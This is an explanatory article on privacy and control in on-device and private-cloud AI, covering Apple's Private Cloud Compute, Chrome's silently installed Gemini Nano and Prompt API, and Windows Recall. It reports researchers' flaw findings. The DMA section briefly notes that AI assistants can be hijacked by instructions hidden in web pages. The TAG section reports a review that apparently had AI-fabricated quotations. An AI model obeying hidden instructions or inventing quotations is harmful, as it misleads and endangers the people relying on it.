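Before sending a request to Private Cloud Compute, the phone receives a short list of servers that are likely to be free. Each server provides a certificate for its hardware and an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. The phone compares that software's digital fingerprint with a public log, which Apple can add to but can't alter without detection. The phone then encrypts the request so that only servers with matching software can read it. According to an Apple support page, the phone sends nothing and shows an alert if the log is inconsistent.

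The server decrypts the letter, generates the summary, sends it back and deletes both. Apple left out the remote login and debugging tools that data-centre staff normally use, and the system has no general-purpose logging. The server also discards its disk encryption keys at every restart, so anything it wrote to disk by mistake becomes unreadable. Apple may still collect the approximate size of a request, which feature it came from and how long it took.

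Outsiders can inspect much of Private Cloud Compute. Apple publishes the software of every production version and lets researchers run it in a simulated server on a Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists the parts with public source code, including the program on the phone that enforces the checks. SecurityWeek puts the rewards for reporting flaws at $50,000 to $1 million. But Apple may take up to 90 days after logging a version to publish it, and most of what it publishes is compiled code, which is slow to analyse. Dittmar and colleagues add that researchers can't rebuild the software from source to confirm that the source and compiled code match.

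### What the phone takes on trust

Apple signs the server software, certifies the hardware, writes the log, and also writes the phone software that checks all of them. If Apple decided to keep people's requests, or a government forced it to, it could sign server software that did so. Phones would accept that software only if its fingerprint were in the public log, where researchers could eventually examine it. Apple could instead change the phones to skip the check, but researchers can take apart phone software too. A breach by Apple is therefore still possible, but it would be hard to carry out on many people without leaving evidence.

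Private Cloud Compute's privacy protections also assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data centre. Even so, Apple allows in its analysis that an attacker with physical access to a server could extract data while the server is processing it.

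To limit the damage, Apple makes it hard to aim such an attack at one person. Suppose there were 10,000 servers and the phone encrypted each request for 10 of them. An attacker who controlled one server could then decrypt about one request in 1,000. Someone who made 100 requests would have a 9.5% chance of exposing at least one, and the attacker couldn't steer that person's requests toward the captured machine. (Apple doesn't give the real numbers.)

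None of this hides the letter's contents, which probably include the patient's name at the top. The relay and the blind signatures conceal who sent the letter only until someone reads it, so the privacy of a document like this depends almost entirely on the server being isolated and deleting the text.

### The same guarantee in Google's buildings

Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only in Apple's data centres on Apple's chips. AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs in Google's data centres, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Intel processors. Nvidia and Intel both offer confidential computing, in which the chip isolates and encrypts a program's data while it is in use so that the machine's owner can't read it.

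According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, protecting a program from the rest of the machine is not enough, because an attacker who controls the rest may be able to infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Apple therefore requires that outsiders be able to inspect all the software on the machine, including the layers underneath the protected program. Apple and Google wrote an open-source version of those lower layers for this purpose, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*.

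Apple also keeps an append-only, cryptographically verifiable ledger of every Google machine in the system. For components that could leak user data, attestation must rely on security hardware from at least two independent vendors. If each of two vendors' hardware had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, the chance of both failing would be one in a million. The failures might well be related, though, since one intruder with access to the building could attack both.

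Like the landlord of a regional data centre, Google could switch the machines off. But it can't replace their software with a version that reads requests, because Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple said in June that the Google servers would reach full protections gradually during the summer preview, so people who tried the early versions had a weaker guarantee than the finished design provides.

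### What independent researchers found

Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that Apple's devices follow the published protocol, with some deviations. They could use the same "single-use" token two to five times, and the servers accepted tokens from another device. The servers also skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published code. These faults mostly help people who want to use the service without permission. An extra value in each token affects privacy more directly because it can show that several requests came from the same device, though only the server that processes a request receives everything needed to link them. Apple responded by clarifying its documentation but didn't change the protocol or the checks.

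Researchers at Ohio State University found a related problem on macOS 26 that let an attacker steal tokens from one device and use them on another, according to Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device*.

A third flaw was more troubling because it exposed a gap in the attestation. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* describes how a researcher at Sentry Security built a malicious archive that could place files on a server while it started up. One file turned on a logging program and sent its output to an outside address. The output included app names, the number of tokens in each request and response times, but not the text of the requests. The attestation covered the installed programs but not the settings files they read, so the altered server looked identical to a clean one.

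Apple paid the researcher $150,000 and has fixed the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record, describes the attacker as having "a privileged network position", which most criminals wouldn't have. The researcher tested the attack only in Apple's simulated server.

None of these findings exposed the text of anyone's request. The last one still shows that even when a phone verifies exactly which program a server is running, the program may not behave as expected. It also supports publishing the software, because publication let an outsider find the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. Usually only the company's own staff could see a similar mistake in an ordinary hosted service.

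### Privacy and location

Apple's products show that running on the device is not the same as being private. The hospital letter leaves the phone for Private Cloud Compute, yet no person at Apple or Google should be able to read it. Meanwhile, a feature that does much of its work on the phone can send out a lot of information. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, a notice from February 2026 that predates the new Siri, the device may process speech without sending the audio to Apple, but Apple stores transcripts of interactions with Siri, may keep them for up to two years and may have staff review some of them. The phone may also send the names of contacts, family members' devices and installed apps. Apple files all this under a random identifier that changes several times an hour, which gives some protection, but the contents of a transcript can still identify a person.

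A feature's privacy depends on what data leaves the device, who can read it on arrival and how long they keep it. Knowing where the model runs answers these questions only when no data leaves the device, as when someone runs llama.cpp with the Wi-Fi off.

Other companies have built similar servers. Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its larger Gemini models with privacy that it compares to on-device processing (Clarke, 2025, *Google's Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple's Approach to Secure Cloud AI*). Google supplies the model, the AI chips and the data centre, so users have fewer outside companies to trust, but there are also fewer to act as a check on Google. Meta's Private Processing does the same for WhatsApp, which had no server that could summarize messages because they are encrypted end to end. In all three systems, users rely on the server's proof of what software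 it is running and on outsiders with the access and patience to examine that software.

### Apple's case for the arrangement

Apple's case for Private Cloud Compute rests first on the requests that a phone can't handle. For most people, the realistic alternative is an ordinary hosted service, where privacy depends on a policy and the staff who carry it out. Private Cloud Compute replaces part of that dependence with a check that the phone performs every time. Users need no technical knowledge and aren't charged for each request, and Apple says it doesn't train its models on their private data or interactions. Apple also tests the whole chain itself, from chip to chat template, which Gerganov called fragile in the case of llama.cpp.

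This is a strong case on privacy, since many people with a hospital letter would be better protected by tapping "Summarize" than by pasting the text into the first chatbot they found. The case is weaker on control, because the design of Private Cloud Compute doesn't require Apple to withhold a local-only setting or to choose the model for everyone. Apple could reply that such settings lead to worse answers and that few people would use them. That may be true, but the settings matter most to the few who would.

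### The six powers on an iPhone

Apple chooses the models for its own features, and the user can't replace AFM 3 Core with a file from Hugging Face. Extensions are a partial exception, because they let people swap Apple's model for another company's hosted model. Their requests then go to that company instead of to Private Cloud Compute. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) reported before the launch that users would be able to make another company's AI service the default for features such as Writing Tools. Apple's September privacy notice describes extensions of this kind for Siri and Image Playground.

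App developers gained much more choice of models in 2026. Apple's Foundation Models framework, the tools apps use to access its on-device model, now also works with Claude, Gemini and any other model whose provider supports Apple's interface. A second framework, Core AI, runs a developer's own model entirely on the device. According to Apple's *What's new in iOS 27*, small developers whose apps have fewer than 2 million first-time downloads can use the models on Private Cloud Compute without paying for the servers. heise online's *Apple releases large cloud model for free to smaller developers* reports that Apple is doing this to boost use of its models. Users benefit indirectly, since they can choose an app whose developer uses a model they like.

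Apple also decides when the models change. Developers can adjust the on-device model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, but they have to keep it compatible with each new release. Apple can also withdraw a tool. In June it told developers that ImageCreator, which let apps generate pictures through Apple's model, would stop working in iOS 27. Developers could instead show Apple's Image Playground screen or find another service.

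No one at Apple should see prompts that stay on the device or go to Private Cloud Compute. The company behind an extension can see the requests sent to that extension. In all three cases, the app where the user typed the text can read it.

Apple does the filtering by training the models to handle sensitive subjects in particular ways and running separate guardrail models for different languages. It also adds a hidden watermark to generated images to mark them as AI-made. Users can't remove the guardrails. Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* reproduces a clause that requires developers to follow Apple's acceptable-use requirements and to "maintain reasonable guardrails" that support them. Apple (2025), the agreement for companies that make apps for their own staff, limits even adapters to purposes that those requirements permit. Since 2026, developers who dislike the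 rules have been able to use a different model in the same framework.

Apple's usage terms allow it to suspend, remove or disable any part of Apple Intelligence at any time without notice, with no exception for features that run on the device. They also let Apple restrict automated or excessive use. Apple already enforces limits on its servers through the tokens. Dittmar and colleagues found that one token was good for about 1,000 requests a day, and that 400 requests in a row could get it blocked for a month or two. A GGUF file on a laptop has no such limits.

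Apple also sets the terms for running models on the device, through the memory it requires, the apps its store accepts and the licences on its tools. In *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, a developer asks on Apple's forum whether a Mac app may use the local connection to Apple's models that Apple's command-line tool opens. The feature is documented and the app would use it on the customer's own computer, but the tool's legal notice forbids "programmatic" use of Apple's models unless Apple expressly permits it.

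### Siri AI and the Digital Markets Act

The European Union has tried to take some of this last power away from Apple. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms to give competitors access on equal terms. The act applies to the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not to the Mac's, which the European Commission hasn't designated.

In June 2026 Apple announced that Siri AI, the new version of its assistant, wouldn't come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with iOS 27, though EU users would get it on Macs. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) argues that regulators would make the company let any rival assistant read messages, make purchases and act inside other apps from the day Siri AI launched. Attackers can hijack such assistants, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which rivals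 would reach the same functions as Siri AI, and wanted 18 months to introduce it.

The Commission rejected that account the next day. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said nothing in the law prevents Apple from launching new products, according to *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026). He said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have had an equal chance with iPhone users.

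The two accounts can be reconciled. The law lets Apple launch Siri AI if it meets a condition, and Apple would rather not launch than meet that condition on the first day. Apple's security concern is serious, since an assistant that can read every message and press every button is an attractive target for attackers. But the concern also applies to Siri AI, which Apple considers safe enough to release elsewhere. The remaining dispute is over whether rivals can get equivalent access with equivalent protection, and whether they should have to wait while Apple builds it.

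Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the matter with the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, in a call on June 30 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). By mid-August the two sides were still giving different explanations for the delay, according to *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026). At that point the law had not yet resulted in a rival assistant with the same access as Siri AI for iPhone owners in the EU, who were also due to go without Siri AI.

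## Gemini Nano in the Chrome browser

Google also puts a language model on people's computers, but through its Chrome browser instead of a new device. Chrome downloads Gemini Nano, a small model in the Gemini family, to desktop computers that meet its hardware requirements. The browser uses the model for some of its own features, and websites can use it too. Many people first heard of it in May 2026, when a privacy researcher published logs of Chrome installing it while nobody was using the computer.

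### Fourteen minutes in April

Alexander Hanff, who lives in Malta, found Gemini Nano on his computer by accident. On April 23, 2026, he created a new Chrome profile (the folder where the browser keeps a user's settings and data) for an automated privacy check of 100 websites. A program opened each site, waited five minutes and moved on, and nobody typed or clicked anything. Six days later, while tidying his disk, Hanff found 4 gigabytes of model weights in the profile.

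In *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, a post on his That Privacy Guy blog, Hanff reconstructs the installation from a macOS log of every file that programs create, change or delete. Chrome created the folder OptGuideOnDeviceModel on April 24 at 16:38:54. About eight minutes later, it unpacked the file weights.bin in the same batch as an update to its list of revoked security certificates. It moved the file into place 14 minutes and 28 seconds after creating the folder. It also registered four smaller models, which Hanff describes as text-safety and prompt-routing models. Chrome's own records for the profile gave the same version number for the model and included the Mac's graphics memory, which the browser had read to decide whether the machine qualified.

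Nobody seriously disputes that Chrome downloads the file without asking. In Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, the reporter agrees and describes finding the file on his own Mac. Not every computer receives it, though. The technology site Chipp.in found no model on a test machine that had on-device AI switched on.

Hanff relies on reports from Windows users for his claim that Chrome downloads the file again after someone deletes it, since his own logs don't cover this. Google has since more or less confirmed those reports. It warns on its help page that removing the files by hand neither turns the features off nor prevents future downloads, according to *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (Kerns, 2026).

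### Google's reply

Google answered that Chrome had offered Gemini Nano since 2024 and that it began rolling out a switch to turn the model off in early 2026. It also said Chrome removes the model automatically when a computer runs low on space. In Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*, a spokesperson adds that the model powers scam detection and tools for developers "without sending your data to the cloud".

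Users can turn off "On-device AI" in Chrome's ordinary settings, which deletes the model and stops Chrome from downloading it again. This is the weak point in Hanff's account, because he wrote that a home user could stop the downloads only by changing Chrome's experimental settings, using tools meant for companies, or uninstalling the browser.

When Parisa Tabriz, the head of Chrome, pointed out that users could opt out, Hanff replied on That Privacy Guy that the switch appears only after Chrome has installed the model. His evidence is that one rollout setting turns on both the background download and the part of the settings page that contains the switch. That shows the two become available together, not that the download comes first. The difference hardly matters in practice, because the switch is on by default and Chrome doesn't announce it. Users can remove the model, but very few could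 have refused it before it was installed.

Kerns reports that Chrome downloads the model only if about 20 gigabytes are free, although the model takes up about 4 once installed. On a laptop with 128 gigabytes of storage, 20 gigabytes is nearly a sixth of the disk. Chrome without the model occupied about 1.5 gigabytes on Kerns's Mac, so the model takes up more than twice as much space as the rest of the browser.

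Google's help page also lists an unmetered connection as a requirement. This partly addresses Hanff's complaint that a 4-gigabyte download could use up a month's mobile data in poorer countries. The requirement may not help a household whose laptop gets online through a mobile router, because the laptop may not detect that the connection is metered.

Hanff's environmental estimate deserves more caution. He multiplies 4 gigabytes by 0.06 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte and 0.25 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which gives 60 grams per computer, about what an average new car in the EU emits in half a kilometre. Google hasn't published how many computers downloaded the model, so Hanff had to guess. The total would be 6,000 tonnes for 100 million computers and 60,000 tonnes for a billion. Network equipment also uses much of its electricity whether or not anyone is downloading, so one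 more download probably adds less than the average per gigabyte implies.

### A local model and a button that doesn't use it

Chrome 147, the current version when Hanff's post appeared, shows an "AI Mode" button in the address bar. AI Mode sends every query to a model on Google's servers, although someone who had just found a 4-gigabyte AI model on their disk might reasonably assume that the button uses that one. Chrome uses the local model for less visible features, such as help with writing in text boxes, suggestions for grouping tabs, page summaries and scam warnings.

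Suppose the person with the hospital letter pastes one sentence into AI Mode to find out what it means. Google receives that sentence. If they draft a reply to the hospital on a web page and ask Chrome to rephrase it, the local model rephrases it. Neither feature makes this difference obvious.

The settings can mislead people in the same way. Thurrott quotes Google's support page as saying that some AI features don't rely on local models and may keep running after the user removes those models. A person who turns off "On-device AI" to protect their privacy therefore loses the features that process text on the computer and keeps the ones that send it to Google. Hanff objects that AI Mode and the local model have separate controls in different places. A single menu showing where each AI feature processes text would solve most of this problem without requiring Google to change either model.

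### The missing words in Chrome 148

In Chrome 147, the text beside the on-device AI switch described models that run on the device "without sending your data to Google servers". Chrome 148 dropped those words. Reddit users noticed the change, and heise online confirmed it on a Mac in its office (*Chrome*).

A further post on That Privacy Guy offers three possible explanations: the promise was always false, Google is about to start sending data, or its lawyers did not want to defend the sentence in court. Hanff regards all three as bad faith. heise online called the purpose unclear and suggested that Google might want to combine local answers with results from hosted models, or might be preparing to let websites use the local model. Neither site had an explanation from Google when it published.

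Heise online's second suggestion seems the most likely, because the old sentence is no longer always true once websites can use the model. For example, a hospital's website might offer to summarize letters with the visitor's local model.

1. The patient pastes a letter into the page, so the page's code now has the text.
2. The code passes the text to Chrome, which runs Gemini Nano on the laptop.
3. Chrome returns the summary to the page's code.
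4. The code can display the summary and stop there. It can also send the letter, the summary or both to the hospital's server, just as any web page can send what people type into it.

In this example, the letter may have left the laptop even though Chrome sent nothing to anyone. If the website belongs to Google, as Gmail does, the text would go to Google's servers. The old promise would then be false, although the model worked exactly as described, so a careful lawyer would remove the promise.

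Other evidence makes Hanff's darker explanations less likely. Google's spokesperson made nearly the same promise when replying to his first post. The product manager for Chrome's built-in AI has written that Chrome sends no record of inputs or outputs to any server, not even for training, and collects only statistics on performance, stability and general usage. Google's *Chrome 148 beta* (2026) dates from April 8, almost four weeks before Hanff's first post, so Google may have changed the text before the controversy began. These are still the company's own assurances, but someone could test them by recording Chrome's network traffic while the local model runs. Hanff has asked Google to publish its own figures for each version.

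When Google deleted the promise, it removed a true and useful statement about Chrome's own features along with the part that had become wrong. It could instead have made the promise more exact, for instance by writing that Chrome itself sends no data, but websites may.

### How web pages use the model

Websites use Gemini Nano through the Prompt API, a set of commands that a web page's code can call. The code can check whether a model is available, open a session, send a prompt containing text, images or sound, and receive an answer. It can also require the answer to follow a format, such as a list of dates or a choice between "complaint" and "question".

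Without the Prompt API, a developer who wants to use a language model on a website has to pay for a hosted one or send a model to each visitor. Ten websites that each sent a 4-gigabyte model would take up 40 gigabytes on the visitor's disk, while the Prompt API lets them share one copy. The model runs on the visitor's computer, so the developer doesn't pay to run it. The text also doesn't have to go to an AI company, which is the main benefit for a visitor who trusts the website but not its suppliers.

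Domenic Denicola, who presented the design for Google's Chrome team, emphasizes that the model has no access to the user's data and never trains on it. A page can ask the model only about what the page supplies, not about the visitor's other tabs or files.

However, the browser chooses the model, not the website, and in Chrome the only one available is Google's. According to *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, from the security company TrendAI, any website with an ordinary secure connection can run the model any number of times without asking visitors for permission or showing that it is in use.

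### Mozilla's objections

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, opposes the Prompt API. According to *Mozilla frets about Google's push to build AI into Chrome*, Mozilla first took a wait-and-see position, then switched to a negative one after talks with Google's developers did not change their plans.

Its main objection is that developers tune prompts to a particular model, adjusting the wording until the answers are good. CyberInsider describes an example from Mozilla's Jake Archibald, who needed small changes to a prompt to correct one model's tone in generated speech. The same changes may do nothing for another model or make its output worse. Developers would then check which model a visitor has and write separate prompts for each, as they wrote separate pages for different browsers in the early 2000s.

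In practice, most developers would probably start with Gemini Nano, since Chrome has more than 64% of the browser market by the figure Hanff cites. Firefox users would then get prompts tuned for Google's model. If the results were poor, they would blame Firefox, and Mozilla would have to obtain Google's model or train one that copies its quirks. A member of the World Wide Web Consortium's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposals for new web features, raised a similar worry in May 2025. According to the minutes in W3C TAG's *Prompt API* (2025), the member said the proposal would use browsers' existing market share to drive adoption of their models.

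Mozilla also objects to the terms. Developers who use the API in Chrome have to accept Google's Generative AI Prohibited Uses Policy, which restricts some legal content, including some "misleading" information. The developer of a website that helps crime writers draft a swindler's letters might not know whether the site complies. Apple also imposes acceptable-use rules on app developers, but they have signed an agreement with Apple. Anyone can publish a web page without a contract with a browser company, and they don't have to accept the company's content policy for the page to play a video.

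Google would have trouble enforcing the policy through the model itself. If Chrome sends no prompts to Google, the company can't see the prompts a website uses, and would have to learn of a breach by visiting the site or hearing a complaint. But a bank or a school may avoid the feature if it isn't sure it meets the terms, even when enforcement is unlikely.

According to a summary on daily.dev, Mozilla also thinks that Google overstated how many web developers want the API. Mozilla proposes testing the idea first in a browser extension that lets developers specify the model. An extension would show how well prompts transfer between models before the web depends on one. It would also reduce the storage saving, because different websites could use different models.

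### The designers' defence and a withdrawn verdict

On August 26, 2025, the TAG published a review that seemed to side with the critics. It called for a minimum level of capability for every browser's model, a way for developers to judge the quality of answers, and protection against misuse of visitors' computers.

Denicola replied the same day that much of the review was wrong. The review criticized the API for lacking required output formats, which the proposal has. It also contained two quotations that he couldn't find in the proposal, and he suspected an AI had made them up. The suspicion had some basis, since the minutes of a meeting two weeks earlier include a remark that the draft looked as if ChatGPT had written it. The next day the TAG apologized, withdrew the verdict and promised a new review. That review was still open in May 2026, so the TAG had neither approved nor rejected the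 API.

Denicola answered several of the complaints well. He explained that browsers must not retain prompts, that the draft specification discusses privacy at length, and that his team was building a shared set of tests. Some TAG members had defended the idea in earlier meetings. One preferred to trust a local model and mentioned sorting data and extracting information from emails as good uses.

The reply is less convincing on whether a page will work equally well in different browsers. The TAG had also quoted the proposal's statement that its designers "do not intend to provide guarantees" of quality, stability or interoperability between browsers, and Denicola didn't contest it. Required formats can restrict two models to answering "complaint" or "question", but they can't make both models give the same answer about the same email. This may not matter much for tasks like summarizing a page,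 where many answers are acceptable, but it matters more when a website acts on the answer, for instance by sending an email to one department instead of another.

The designers and their critics also disagree about computing power. The TAG worried that websites could use visitors' computers to answer other people's prompts. If a computer generates 20 tokens per second and someone leaves a page open for ten minutes, the site gets 12,000 tokens. From 10,000 visitors, it gets 120 million, using their electricity. Denicola said it was false that the proposal ignores this risk and pointed to a section of the specification. TrendAI found that Chrome has no rate limit, which suggests that the section hasn't led to a firm cap. A small icon would at least let visitors notice when a page is running the model.

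Google went ahead despite Mozilla's opposition, and websites can already use Gemini Nano in Chrome. Developers may come to rely on the model's behavior before other browsers agree on a standard, the outcome Mozilla wanted to avoid.

### Whether Chrome needed consent

Hanff's main legal claim rests on Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, best known as the source of cookie banners. It requires anyone who stores information on a person's device, or reads information already stored there, to get that person's prior consent. An exception covers storage strictly necessary to provide a service the person has explicitly requested. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal data.

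He argues that a 4-gigabyte file is information, that Chrome stored it on his computer without his agreement, and that Chrome works without it. He adds that a chance to opt out later can't replace consent beforehand. He also alleges breaches of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and a crime under Maltese law, but those claims depend on more assumptions, such as that measuring a computer's memory creates a personal profile.

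The likely defence is that the model is part of the browser. People who install Chrome ask for a complete, up-to-date program, and programs constantly add files without asking about each one. Chrome did this with the list of revoked certificates that arrived in the same batch as the model. If every new file needed its own consent, people would soon stop reading the requests, as many already have with cookie notices.

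This works for the certificate list, which Chrome needs to open websites safely, but less well for a model whose features the user has never opened. Google's best case is scam detection, because a warning has to be ready before the user meets the scam and can't wait for a request. But Chrome runs with the switch off, so it is hard to call the model strictly necessary. Help with writing is harder to defend, since Chrome could download the model when someone first asks for that help. The download would take a little over five minutes at 100 megabits per second, which is a nuisance but not a reason to skip consent. Hanff's claim looks strong for a profile like his, in which nobody had used any AI feature, and weaker for someone who had already asked Chrome to rewrite a paragraph.

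Google would avoid the dispute by asking users once before the download and listing its size and features, as Hanff proposed. But Google might expect many people to decline. Those people would not get scam warnings, and websites could use the Prompt API on fewer computers.

EU law may also change. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a position in 2026. It says the position would keep the rule in the ePrivacy Directive but exempt more purposes from consent, including device security. Chrome uses the same model for scam detection, which might fall under the security exemption, and for writing help, which probably wouldn't. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament.

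No regulator or court is publicly known to have taken up the case. Hanff's list of posts in late November 2026 mentions complaints about other companies but none about Gemini Nano.

An earlier complaint suggests that a ruling could be hard to get. In April, Hanff complained to Malta's data protection regulator that Anthropic's desktop app had written small configuration files into the folders of several browsers without asking. The regulator replied, in correspondence published on That Privacy Guy, that it could apply the ePrivacy rules only to companies established in Malta, and directed him to Ireland. Hanff says that Ireland's regulator has refused such cases from people who live elsewhere. Google's European business is also based in Ireland, so a complaint about Chrome from Malta would probably face the same problem. The lack of a case is therefore weak evidence that Google complied with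 the law.

### The six powers in Chrome

Who holds each power depends partly on whether Chrome or a website is using the model.

| Power | Chrome's own features | A website that uses the Prompt API |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model | Google | Google. The site can use it or pay for another |
| Changing it | Google, through downloads in the background | Google. The site's prompts may then work differently |
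| Seeing prompts and outputs | Chrome, on the computer | Chrome and the website, which can send them on |
| Filtering | Google, through training and smaller safety models | Google, plus any filter the site adds |
| Stopping its use | The user, an employer or Google | Those three and the website |
| Setting the terms | Google, through its requirements for memory, disk space and connection | Google, which adds its Prohibited Uses Policy |

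The user's one clear power is to turn the model off for every use at once. The switch doesn't let someone keep scam warnings while blocking websites from using the model, or allow it for a hospital's site but not an advertiser's. Browsers already let users grant camera and microphone access one website at a time. Unlike that access, the model gives a website no new information about the visitor, but it does use the visitor's processor and battery.

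Google also decides when the model changes. Someone with a downloaded model file can keep the old version, but a website that tuned its prompts to one version of Gemini Nano can't keep its visitors' browsers on that version. After an update, visitors may see worse summaries without knowing that the model has changed.

People who dislike these arrangements can avoid them more easily than iPhone owners can. They can turn the model off, install another browser and run a model of their own on the same laptop. Website developers have less freedom, because they can't choose which browser their visitors use.

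## Windows Recall and the record that local AI leaves on a computer

Recall, a Microsoft feature on some Windows laptops, takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and uses AI models on the computer to build a searchable history of what the user has seen. If someone summarizes a hospital letter using llama.cpp with the Wi-Fi off, the letter isn't sent to any AI provider, but Recall can still capture the letter and its summary from the screen. Microsoft says it can't view this history, so the controversy since 2024 has mostly been about who else can view it.

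### From screenshot to search result

Recall runs only on Copilot+ PCs, Windows computers with a fast NPU. Microsoft's *Manage Recall* lists the other requirements, including 16 gigabytes of working memory and 50 gigabytes of free storage. In April 2026, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* (2026).

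Once a user turns it on, Recall saves a snapshot when the screen has changed since the last one. At one snapshot every five seconds, an eight-hour day could produce up to 5,760. Text-recognition software extracts the words in each snapshot, and a model converts text and images into lists of numbers called vectors. Text and images with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. Recall also converts a search into a vector and shows the snapshots whose vectors are nearest to it. Someone who has forgotten which online shop had a red sofa can type "sofa" and get a snapshot of the page.

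Windows sets aside 75 gigabytes for snapshots on a computer with 512 gigabytes of storage. Recall deletes the oldest snapshots only when that space is full, unless someone sets a time limit.

### The first version and its withdrawal

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, and planned to turn it on by default. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, found that Recall kept its database in plain text. Alexander Hagenah, another researcher, released a program called TotalRecall that extracted the database's contents.

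Windows encrypts the disk, but this mainly protects a laptop stolen while switched off. After the owner signs in, Windows decrypts files for any program running under the owner's account, including malware from an email attachment. Recall had already turned the pictures into text, so someone who stole the data could search for "password" without looking at the images. When Beaumont tried ordinary data-stealing malware on this version, the malware sent data out before Microsoft's antivirus program caught it, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*.

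In June 2024 Microsoft postponed the release and limited Recall to volunteer testers. The testers received a redesigned version in November, and Microsoft released it to all owners of Copilot+ PCs on April 25, 2025. Eleven days earlier, the University of Pennsylvania's information security office warned of "substantial and unacceptable" problems with security, legality and privacy, and urged the university's administrators to disable Recall. In 2026, Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* still labelled Recall a preview.

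### What the redesign changed

Recall now stays off until each user turns it on, and people can remove it from Windows. According to Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), Recall encrypts every snapshot with a separate key and protects the keys with a security chip. It decrypts and searches the snapshots in an enclave, an isolated part of memory that even the computer's administrator can't read. To open the history, the user signs in with Windows Hello, Microsoft's face and fingerprint recognition system. The enclave then releases the snapshots the user asked for, and the permission expires after a while.

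The encryption seems to work. The tester in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* could not open the database and image files directly. The sign-in is weaker than it sounds, because Recall requires a face or fingerprint during setup but afterwards also accepts a PIN, which can be as short as four digits. Microsoft says it allows the PIN so that a broken sensor doesn't lock people out of their own history. Testers at Tom's Hardware and in The Register's *Tested* (2025) both used the PIN to read the history from a second computer through TeamViewer, a remote-access program.

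Microsoft also added a filter, on by default, that tries to keep passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers out of the snapshots. The table shows what Tom's Hardware found in late 2024 and what The Register found in August 2025.

| On the screen | Tester | Did Recall save it? |
|---|---|---|
| Card details at two online shops | Tom's Hardware | No |
| Card number in Notepad, next to "Capital One Visa" | Tom's Hardware | Yes |
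| US Social Security number in a loan application | Tom's Hardware | Yes |
| Home-made web form asking for a card number | Tom's Hardware | Yes |
| Another home-made card form | The Register | Only without wording such as "Enter payment info" |
| Online bank account | The Register | The balance and deposits, but not the account number |
| Text file of usernames and passwords | The Register | Only without the words "username" and "password" |
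| Social Security number in Word | The Register | Three digits after "My SS#:", all of them after "Soc:" |
| Photo of a passport | The Register | Only when another window partly covered it |

The filter may have improved between the two tests, although the testers used different forms. The later results suggest that it relies heavily on the words near a private detail, and people label such details in too many ways for any list of words to cover. A thief may need only one screen that the filter missed. If sensitive details appear on five screens a day and the filter catches 95% of them, it would still miss 45 in 180 days.

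The hospital letter would probably stay in the history even if the filter worked perfectly, because the filter looks for details such as passwords and card numbers, not diagnoses. Users can exclude apps and websites, but they have to think of them in advance.

### Who can reach the record

Keeping Recall's data on the computer almost completely removes the threat of mass theft. A hosted version would be much more dangerous, because an intruder in Microsoft's data centres could steal millions of people's histories at once.

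But Recall also creates a record that didn't exist before. Without it, a web page someone read and closed usually left little more than a line in the browser's history. Apple's Private Cloud Compute receives the hospital letter but deletes it after answering, while Recall is designed to keep what it captures. Anyone who gets into the computer can therefore find more, and find it faster, than they could without Recall.

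Malware is the best-studied of these threats. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* describes TotalRecall Reloaded, a new tool that Hagenah released in 2026. It attacks AIXHost.exe, the program that displays the history, rather than the enclave. AIXHost.exe runs outside the enclave, and Windows lets the user's other programs insert code into it. The tool inserts its code without administrator rights, waits for the user to sign in to Recall, and then copies the decrypted snapshots and text. Even without a sign-in, it can still take the most recent snapshots and delete the whole database, according to Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not*. Beaumont confirmed the technique and saw no alerts from security software.

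Microsoft closed Hagenah's report on April 3, saying the tool's behavior was within Recall's documented design. It has a point, since malware running under someone's account can already take screenshots and read most of their files. But those screenshots start only when the malware arrives, whereas Recall also lets it collect what the user read in the months before. Microsoft had also written in 2024 that the expiring permission restricts malware that tries to "ride along" with a user's sign-in, which is how Hagenah's tool works. Microsoft didn't claim to prevent such attacks, but many readers would have expected more protection from that sentence.

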